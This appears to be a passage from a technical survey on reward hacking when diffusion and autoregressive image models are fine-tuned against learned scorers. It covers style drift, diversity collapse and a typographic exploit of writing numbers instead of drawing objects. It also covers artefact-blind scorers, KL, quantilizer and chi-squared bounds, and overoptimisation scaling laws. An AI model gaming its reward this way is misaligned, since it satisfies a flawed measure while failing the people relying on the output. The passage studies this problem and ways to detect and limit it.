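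Changes in style are harder to classify as reward hacking. The aesthetic predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. DDPO's shift from photo-like animals to drawings may therefore reflect the raters' taste, and it is a failure only if the user wanted a photo.

Black and colleagues saw a similar drift when they rewarded images whose LLaVA descriptions matched the prompt. Nearly all the pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess became more cartoon-like, though the reward had no term for style. They suggest that such scenes may appear mostly as illustrations in the pretraining data, or that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to describe. Only the second explanation would involve a bias in the scorer.

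### Losing variety

Clark and colleagues' DRaFT models collapsed into producing near-copies of one picture. The researchers count this as reward hacking and blame gaps in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the term mainly for this kind of collapse, in which a model produces only a very small subset of the possible images. It argues that the collapse is inevitable if nothing restricts the optimisation.

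A model can maximize average reward by always producing the highest-reward image, since no distribution of images can have a higher average. This is true even if the reward is true quality. Making the scorer more accurate doesn't help, because a scorer that rates images one at a time can't measure variety. Clark and colleagues randomly disabled parts of the scorer during training, but this failed to preserve variety because averaging over the random changes gives another reward function with its own best image.

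A KL penalty reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the prior generates 1,000 different images equally often, and one is slightly better, so the scorer correctly gives it a reward 0.1 higher than the others. In the tilted distribution with $\beta=0.01$, that image is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as any other, and makes up 96% of the output.

The training method also affects how much variety is lost. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a clipped policy-gradient method like DDPO's, with LOOP, which draws several samples per prompt. On the aesthetic task, PPO had the lowest variety for all four prompts shown (hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah). LOOP with four samples per prompt had the highest reward and more variety than PPO. PPO's loss of variety therefore wasn't simply a result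 of reaching a high aesthetic score, at least for these animals.

### Writing a number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues describe one exploit in their paper's appendix on overoptimisation. They used the LLaVA reward with prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and the model learned to write something like that number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

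This is a typographic attack, which exploits the tendency of some vision models to treat writing in an image as evidence of what the image shows. If rough letters raised the reward in a few samples, the policy gradient made the steps that produced them more likely, so the image model didn't need to plan the trick or even spell correctly. Drawing exactly six turtles is presumably harder to discover through small random changes. The appendix shows example images of the exploit but doesn't report how often it occurred.

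The reward in this case does cover the goal, because a correct description would reveal the wrong number of turtles. The failure occurs because LLaVA misreads the picture. A counting program that ignored writing in the image would block this exploit, though the image model might find others.

### Saturated colours, simple scenes and distorted objects

Learned scorers also have less obvious biases. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the images generally became more colourful and less photorealistic. Training on PickScore or the aesthetic predictor gave noticeably different styles. In the previous section's comparison with reinforcement learning, the gradient-based methods ReFL and DRaFT added excessive detail and high-frequency noise while optimising ImageReward.

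Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied such biases more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that generates an image one token at a time, whereas a diffusion model removes noise from the whole image. Their training results therefore don't directly show how a diffusion model would behave, but they are relevant here because the researchers tested scorers that are also used as rewards for diffusion models.

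They used four reward settings:

- HPSv2 alone;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPSv2 and the detector together.

Eight scores were tracked over about 3,000 training steps. When the detector or ORM was the reward, its score rose steadily, but HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA (an image-quality scorer) clearly fell. When HPSv2 was the reward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose, while the detector's and ORM's scores fell. The scores in this run collapsed shortly after step 1,200. PickScore and two other general scorers showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

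The images fit these numbers. HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, even when combined with the detector. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. All four settings also produced distortions such as implausible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends to the 1-billion-parameter version.

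### Which scorers notice a distorted object?

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people judged only one to have visible artefacts. A scorer got one point for giving the clean image a higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
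| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (general quality) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

Guessing would give 50% on the 202 pairs, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPSv2 and DeQA were indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing, which suggests that something about the flawed images raised the scores these two models gave. The pairs come from a small, curated set, so the exact percentages may not hold for other images.

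The detector and ORM failed in a different way. They gave both images the same score in over 70% of pairs, though when the scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. A tied score doesn't penalise the distortion, so distorted objects can become more common during optimisation as a side effect of some other change.

The errors on individual pairs can be large. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, while ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0. An optimiser choosing between these two images would pick the flawed one under either reward.

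### Adding a reward for images without artefacts

Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for this blind spot, called ArtifactReward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, without changing its weights. The model receives an image and a question asking whether it contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is

$$\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. In each round, it looked at cases the model had got wrong, proposed new wordings and kept the best ones. The final version lists things to look for, such as blending errors and irregular lighting, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic effects.

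ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the 202 pairs. This figure would be too high if the images used to tune it overlapped with the test pairs. The other scorers had no such tuning. Training results are a better test. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave on WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics.

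| Janus-Pro size | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B | HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B | HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
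| 7B | HPSv2 + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| 7B | HPSv2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

Whether HPSv2 caused hacking depended on the size of the model. The small model improved on every measure, so by GPT-4o's marks it wasn't hacking in the formal sense, despite its garish colours. The large model's images became more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, and its overall mark fell below what it was before reward training. A weak model has more to gain from an imperfect reward, which may explain the difference.

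Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every reward setting Hong and colleagues tried, for both model sizes. It usually lowered the aesthetic score, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour. On a second benchmark, perceived quality scores also rose, though by less than 0.002 in some settings. Both benchmarks use AI models as judges, and ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model. A comparison by human raters would be stronger evidence that the images improved.

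### How researchers detect hacking

No single measurement detects all three problems. The usual checks are held-out scorers, human comparisons and measures of variety.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse. It checks for semantic collapse with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. All three take the prompt as input, so their scores should fall if a model trained on the aesthetic predictor begins to draw the wrong animal. It checks for diversity collapse by measuring the average distance between pairs of images with LPIPS and DreamSim, two networks built to approximate how different two images look to people.

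The average LPIPS distance depends on which pairs of images are compared. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* reports it both across all images and within each prompt. If a model has learned one fixed picture for each of 45 animals, the distance within each prompt is zero, but the distance across all images can still be large because the animals look different. If the model instead ignores its prompts, as in the aesthetic experiment above, both distances fall.

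A high distance between images isn't always a good sign either. Broken images can also differ a lot from each other, as in the guidance experiments, where extreme scales seemed to increase variety. Variety measures are therefore useful only alongside a check on quality.

Human comparison is the most direct check on quality. In the study by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, it showed that ReFL's high ImageReward score was misleading. But raters who see one image per model can't tell whether a model makes the same picture every time. For that, they would need to see several images for the same prompt, and preferably for several prompts.

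### Why agreement among scorers is weak evidence

Held-out scorers are much cheaper than human raters, so most papers rely on them. They work best if their errors are unrelated to those of the training scorer. A simple model shows what happens otherwise. Let the training scorer and the held-out scorer be

$$r_1=q+s+e_1,\qquad r_2=q+s+e_2,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is an error that both scorers share, such as overrating saturated colour, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate errors. Assume that all four components are independent Gaussians with variance 1 under the prior. Tilting the prior by $r_1/\beta$ then raises the average of any sum $y$ of these components by $\mathrm{Cov}(y,r_1)/\beta$. The increases are

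- $3/\beta$ for the training scorer,
- $2/\beta$ for the held-out scorer,
- $1/\beta$ for true quality.

The held-out scorer's increase correctly excludes the gain from $e_1$, but half of that increase still comes from the shared error. Averaging ten held-out scorers of the same kind would give the same $2/\beta$, because averaging removes only their separate errors. True quality still rises in this linear example, but if people like richer colours only up to a point, both scores can keep rising after true quality starts to fall.

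In Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 run, the aesthetic score rose along with HPSv2, so a developer who checked only the aesthetic score would have concluded that training was going well. Both scorers build on CLIP, and neither detected artefacts reliably in the pair test. The detector and ORM revealed the problem because they measure something else.

If PickScore falls while GenEval rises during GenEval training, the model may be exploiting the detector, or it may be sacrificing some visual appeal to get the objects right. *Reward Score Matching* argues that its GenEval gains aren't hacking because CLIP's measure of prompt-matching also rose. The CLIP result supports the claim that the images match their prompts better, but it is weak evidence about whether they look as good as before.

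### Comparing methods at equal reward

A method that learns slowly can appear resistant to hacking because it hasn't raised the training reward as much. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore plot a held-out score against the training reward instead of against training time. They call the result cross-reward generalisation. If the held-out score falls or rises only slowly as the training reward goes up, they take it as a sign of overoptimisation.

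They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three settings: training on the aesthetic predictor and checking with ImageReward, training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore, and training on PickScore and checking with HPSv2. The first setting is the most informative because it is the only one whose scorers have different base networks.

At a given training reward, the paper's method, TDPO, had better held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp in all three settings. In example images from models chosen to have aesthetic scores of about 7, DDPO's and AlignProp's pictures had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while TDPO's were more varied and realistic. TDPO's advantage also held for animals outside the training prompts.

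Much as in *DPOK*, TDPO subtracts the prediction of a second network, the critic, from the final reward, which gives each denoising step its own reward. TDPO also updates the weights after each denoising step, making 100 updates per batch of images instead of DDPO's usual two. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also gave DDPO 100 updates per batch, it learned faster but overoptimised more, so frequent updates alone don't explain TDPO's results.

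An extended version, TDPO-R, periodically resets the critic's active neurons, those that respond to the inputs, to new initial values. This improved the held-out score further, whereas resetting the inactive neurons made it worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this is because active neurons overfit to early training experience, while inactive ones act as a restraint.

At equal reward, the differences between methods can be small. *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares DDPO with a method that adds a reward for fast denoising and shortens the sampling runs used in training. Training stopped for both when the aesthetic score reached 6.5. With full-length sampling, DDPO had a PickScore of 21.72 and an ImageReward of 1.00, while the new method had 21.84 and 1.01. The average LPIPS distance was 0.579 for DDPO and 0.587 for the new method. The new method was slightly better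 on each measure, but a comparison after equal training time would also have reflected how far each method had raised the aesthetic score.

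## Why should staying near the prior help, and when can it fail?

If a model generates a badly overrated image once in a million attempts, the scorer's mistake hardly matters, but it does matter once optimisation makes such images common. Staying near the prior limits how common they can become, and for some kinds of error the limit is easy to calculate. Staying near the prior does not protect against other errors, including any that the prior's ordinary images already trigger.

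### A cap on rare exploits

Call an image an exploit if the scorer rates it far above its true quality. Let $\delta$ be the share of exploits among the prior's images, $s$ their share after steering, and $K$ the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the prior that the search may reach. Sorting all images into just two groups, exploits and the rest, cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. Therefore

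$$K \;\ge\; s\log\frac{s}{\delta}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; s\log\frac1\delta-\log 2 .$$

The last step drops the positive term $(1-s)\log\frac{1}{1-\delta}$ and uses the fact that the entropy of a two-way split, $-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)$, is at most $\log 2$. Rearranging gives

$$s \;\le\; \frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/\delta)} .$$

For exploits with a prior probability of one in a million and a budget of one nat, the cap is 1.69/13.8, or about 12%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives a limit of 9.5%. A distribution can reach this limit by raising the exploits' total probability to 9.5% and reducing the probability of all other outputs in proportion.

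This protects against exploits, since without a budget their share could be 100%. But one nat still allows them to become about 95,000 times as common as they were. Making exploits rarer under the prior lowers the cap only slowly, because the cap depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. At one in a trillion, it is still 6%. With 13.8 nats, exploits that were one in a million can make up all of a model's output. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of 50 denoising steps can move the output distribution up to 32 nats from the prior, so the cap gives no useful limit for that method.

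### How fast the average error can grow

Scorers also make many small errors, and a budget limits the average size of the error. Let $e(x)=r(x)-q(x)$ be the scorer's error, shifted to average zero under the prior. Assume its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^{t\,e(x)}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t>0$.

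The calculation behind the tilted distribution showed that average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence never exceeds $\beta\log Z$. Put $\beta=1$ and use $t\,e(x)$ as the reward. Then, for any distribution $p$ within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[e] \;\le\; \frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[e] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same short argument to bound the gain in true reward. Applied to the error, the argument shows that true quality must have risen if the reward has risen by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $K=2$ nats, any reward gain above 1 includes a real improvement. But this test requires knowing $\sigma$, which nobody can know without a measure of true quality.

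If the error always lies within an interval of width $w$, the bound holds with $\sigma=w/2$, which makes it $w\sqrt{K/2}$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives this version and warns that it can be loose. The bound reaches $w$ at two nats and is uninformative beyond that, because the average error can't change by more than $w$ anyway. The square root also means that the bound allows a relatively large increase in error for a small first step. At 0.01 nats, the average error can already have grown by $0.14\sigma$.

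### Three kinds of image

A small example shows how suddenly the protection can run out. Suppose the prior generates only three kinds of image:

| Image | Prior probability | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 3 | −1 |

The scorer is right about 9,999 images in 10,000. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling gives the tilted distributions:

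| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Exploit's share | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 8% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 2.27 | 22% | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 6.48 | 72% | 2.40 | −0.48 |

At $\beta=1$, the exploit's weight is only 0.0001 times $e^3$, or 0.002. At $\beta=0.25$, it is 0.0001 times $e^{12}$, or about 16, which is three times the good image's weight. True quality peaks at 0.45 near $\beta=0.41$, so stopping at 0.4 would be almost optimal. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.25 triples the reward but makes the images worse than with no optimisation.

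The cap from before holds throughout. At 6.48 nats it limits the exploit to 78%, not far above the actual 72%.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in a 2016 workshop paper on what she called quantilizers. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the motivation in its announcement, *New paper* (2015), using the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market. A pure maximiser would try to win as much as possible, even if that caused a crash.

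A quantilizer ranks the options that the prior would generate and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Nothing becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. So for any cost $c(x)\ge0$, including costs that nobody thought to put in the reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[c]=\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,c(x)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

If one ordinary trading strategy in a million causes a crash, picking from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts.

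The quantilizer gets the highest average reward possible under such a cap, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-ranked options. Its KL divergence from the prior is $\log(1/q)$. In the three-image example, the top tenth consists of exactly the good images and the exploit. Random draws from it are exploits 0.1% of the time and have an average true quality of 0.998, at a divergence of 2.30 nats. The tilted distribution with $\beta=1/3$ has nearly the same divergence, 2.27 nats, but 22% of its images are exploits.

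KL divergence therefore doesn't determine how much protection a method gives. The tilted distribution has the highest expected reward for a given KL, but in this example it achieves that by making the exploit over 2,000 times as likely. Quantilizers and best-of-$N$ use only the ranking of rewards, so raising the exploit's reward from 3 to 300 wouldn't affect them. Best-of-60 reaches a true quality of 0.99 here, against 0.45 for the best tilt.

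A quantilizer for images takes a lot of computation when $q$ is small, because it needs roughly $1/q$ draws to return one image. Putting the cap into a fine-tuning loss requires knowing how probable each image is under both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The guarantee also assumes that the prior's average cost is acceptable. If exploits make up more than a fraction $q$ of the prior's output, they can fill the whole selection.

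### Errors on common images

The cap on exploits is only as good as their rarity. At $\delta=0.5$ it exceeds 100% for any budget at all.

Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs, whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.31 under the prior. He compares two flawed scorers. Scorer A overrates the two rarest outputs, giving them 0.92 and 1.00. Scorer B scores those two accurately but gives 0.90 to the most common output, whose true reward is 0.

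With scorer A, tilting first raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it, reaching 0.40 at $\beta=0.05$. Best-of-$N$ peaks at 0.68 and falls towards 0.10 as $N$ grows. With scorer B, both methods lower the true reward from the start. At $\beta=0.05$, the distribution for scorer A is 2.66 nats from the prior and still has a higher true reward than the prior. The distribution for scorer B is only 0.47 nats away at the same $\beta$, but its true reward drops to 0.09.

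In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the scorer overrates one of them. A distribution 0.28 nats from the prior that favours a harmless output is safer than one only 0.013 nats away that favours the overrated output. Distance from the prior therefore limits the possible damage, but within that limit the damage depends on which outputs become more likely.

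Reward errors on common images are probably widespread in image generation. In Hong and colleagues' pair test, the aesthetic predictor gave the visibly flawed image the higher score more often than the clean one. Flawed hands and duplicated limbs are not rare in image models' output. A penalty that pulls the model back towards the prior therefore pulls it towards a distribution that already includes these flaws, although it can still slow the rise in their frequency.

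### When errors have heavy tails

The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ assumed light tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that without this assumption, a KL penalty may protect against nothing. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.)

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$. Suppose the scorer's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the prior, for $t\ge1$. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500 when they occur. Now raise their probability to one in a thousand. The average error goes up by about 1.5, and the KL divergence is

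$$0.001\,\big(\log 10^{6}-1\big)\approx 0.013\ \text{nats}.$$

If we do the same with errors above a million, raising their probability from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-6}$, the average error still goes up by 1.5, but the divergence is only 0.00003 nats. Raising the threshold further gives the same gain with a divergence that approaches zero, so some distributions have an enormous average reward, almost no divergence from the prior and no better true quality. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

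Quantilization can also fail. Kwa and colleagues study keeping only samples whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is quantilization with a $q$ that shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to the prior's level as the threshold rises, because almost every sample that passes does so because of a huge error. If the tails are light enough, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

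Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot followed a roughly normal distribution. On random text the evidence was less clear. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move the chatbot by over 13 nats while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. None of these results looks like a heavy tail, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts.

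They didn't test image scorers. Strictly speaking, no image scorer can have a heavy tail, because a digital image has finitely many possible values, so its score has a maximum. The argument still applies if a few rare images have rewards far outside the usual range. Clipping the reward prevents such extremes. In the three-image example, capping rewards at 1 raises true quality at $\beta=0.25$ from −0.48 to 0.86. However, somebody has to know where to set the cap, and it removes any incentive to produce images that really are better than the limit.

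Light tails aren't enough either if the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard Gaussian, and the scorer is exact except on mediocre images (quality between −1 and 1), where it makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality, but nearly every image with a very high reward is a mediocre one that it overrated, so even the strictest selection cannot push average quality beyond 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains most of the overoptimisation that researchers see in practice.

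### The argument for χ² divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of $p(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, so it barely registers the difference between an image that has become 1,000 times as likely and one that has become a million times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}-1\right].$$

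In the heavy-tailed example, shifting the search from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million lowers KL from 0.013 to 0.00003 nats but raises χ² from 1,000 to a million. The quantilizer and the tilted distribution also differ in χ² when both have a KL of about 2.3 nats, with a χ² of 9 for the quantilizer and 477 for the tilted distribution.

Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. Measure the reward and true quality in standard deviations under the prior, and let $\rho>0$ be the correlation between them there. Then

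$$\text{gain in quality}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{gain in reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The standardised reward equals $\rho$ times the standardised quality plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $p_{\text{ref}}$ to $p$ can raise the average of that remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The argument assumes nothing about the tails except finite variances, and it allows the error to depend on quality.

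The first section's Gaussian example, with reward $x$ and true quality $x-x^2/4$, shows how strong the guarantee is. The correlation is 0.94, and tilting to a mean of $m$ gives a χ² of $e^{m^2}-1$. At $m=1$ the theorem guarantees a quality gain of 0.63, and the actual gain is 0.75. The guaranteed gain reaches zero at about $m=1.87$, just before true quality peaks at $m=2$. It would reach zero at a much smaller $m$ if the correlation were weaker, and real scorers correlate far less well with human judgement.

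A χ² budget also limits rare exploits more tightly than a KL budget does. If exploits have a share $\delta$ of the prior, their share after steering is at most about $\delta+\sqrt{\delta\,\chi^2}$. Shifting a Gaussian until its KL divergence from the original is one nat gives a χ² divergence of 6.4. Under a χ² budget of 6.4, one-in-a-million exploits can reach 0.25% of the output, compared with 9.5% under a KL budget of one nat.

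The difference comes from how the optimal distribution reweights images. Subtracting $\beta\chi^2$ from the average reward multiplies each image's prior probability by a factor proportional to its reward above some threshold, whereas subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence makes that factor grow exponentially with reward. In the three-image example with $\beta=0.05$ (which isn't comparable to a $\beta$ for KL), the exploit's factor is three times the good image's, so the exploit has a share of only 0.3% and the average true quality is 0.99.

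The experimental gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems in five simulated settings, including a language model that they optimised against a small reward model and checked with a larger one. For each type of penalty, they took the best result across many penalty strengths. In the language task, the true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. χ² therefore beat KL by 0.13, which is half the standard deviation of the KL runs. The best χ² variant beat the best KL variant in three of the other four settings and lost in pandemic control.

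None of the five settings involves images. χ² is also hard to compute for a diffusion model, because the image probabilities are intractable and χ², unlike KL, doesn't split into a sum over denoising steps. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the optimised system's behaviour from the base system's. Such an estimate is least reliable for the rare, extreme cases that χ² is supposed to catch.

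### The overoptimisation laws of 2022

The classic measurements of how quality changes with distance from the prior come from language models. To avoid the cost of human raters, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3-type models against the smaller reward models and measured how the large one scored the results.

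With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the scorer, the true reward relative to the starting model followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

Both curves rise and then fall, with the best-of-$N$ curve peaking at $d=a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The Gaussian example follows the best-of-$N$ formula exactly, because its quality gain of $m-m^2/4$ equals $\sqrt2\,d-d^2/2$.

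Larger scorers had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Two of the findings complicate relying on a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL than best-of-$N$ did for a similar amount of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing different methods by their KL. Adding a penalty also didn't improve the true reward at any given KL distance, and only made the model stop sooner, much like ending the training early. They caution that this second result may depend on their training settings.

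*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that, like Diffusion-DPO, learn directly from preference pairs. The formula fit quality, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. These experiments also used language models.

### Setting the budget from the amount of data

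If quality peaks at some distance from the pretrained model, developers would like to know that distance before training. Aouad and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that the distance budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer.

In their model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $f$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2fM$ are relevant. Nothing is known about the others, so the best anyone can do is to pick the best of those $2fM$. The highest of $n$ Gaussian draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean on average. Together with the earlier bound, this gives

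$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2fM)\}}.$$

The data don't support a budget beyond roughly $\log(fM)$. HPSv2's 798,000 choices would support about 7 nats if one image in a thousand were relevant to each prompt, and ten times as many choices would add only 2.3 nats. But a 7-nat budget allows an exploit with a prior probability of one in a million to reach a probability of up to 56%. A budget that suits the amount of data can therefore still be far too large if the scorer has a serious blind spot.

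The experiments again used a reward model in place of people, this time with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer, they found the highest true reward that best-of-$N$ could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest scorer, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. This test therefore can't distinguish the proposed law, $\sqrt{\log M}$, from $\log M$. The proposed law did fit better for the two larger scorers when the comparisons were free of noise. Reweighting the samples exponentially gave similar results, but they did not train a model against these scorers.

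The theory leaves out the most dangerous part of the problem, which is that a neural scorer may give an unfamiliar image a very high score. The theory's ideal scorer gives the average reward to any response that nobody has compared, so exceeding the budget wastes effort but does no harm. A neural scorer can also generalise correctly from similar images, which the independence assumption rules out. For image models, the logarithm is a reason to expect slow returns from extra data, but the number of nats is only a rough guide.

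### Near the generator, far from the scorer's data

In both sets of language experiments, the scorers were trained on text from the model being optimised or a close relative, so staying near that model also meant staying near the scorers' training data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in quality to samples moving away from that data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training set, a scorer may learn to reward length and keep doing so long after extra length stops improving the answers.

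Public image scorers mostly learned from the output of other, older generators. Write $D$ for the distribution of images in the scorer's training data. Since $\frac{p}{D}=\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{D}$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,D)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{D(x)}\right].$$

A penalty controls only the first term. Suppose half of a new generator's images are in a style that makes up one in 10,000 of the scorer's training images. Even before optimisation, images in that style each add at least $\log 5{,}000$, or 8.5 nats, on average to the second term. Optimisation can then increase the style's share from 50% to 100% while adding 0.69 nats to the first term. The penalty for this change would be small, although every image would then be in a style that the scorer was barely trained on.

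The bounds in this section still hold in such a case, but they only limit how much the average error grows beyond its value under the prior, which may already be large. The spread $\sigma$ is also measured over the prior's images, so an unfamiliar generator makes it larger. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee requires the reward to correlate with quality on the prior's images. They justify this for learned rewards by assuming that people judged samples from the base model, but most image scorers weren't trained that way. HPSv3 distinguishes poorly between Qwen-Image's pictures, which suggests that the mismatch can be substantial.

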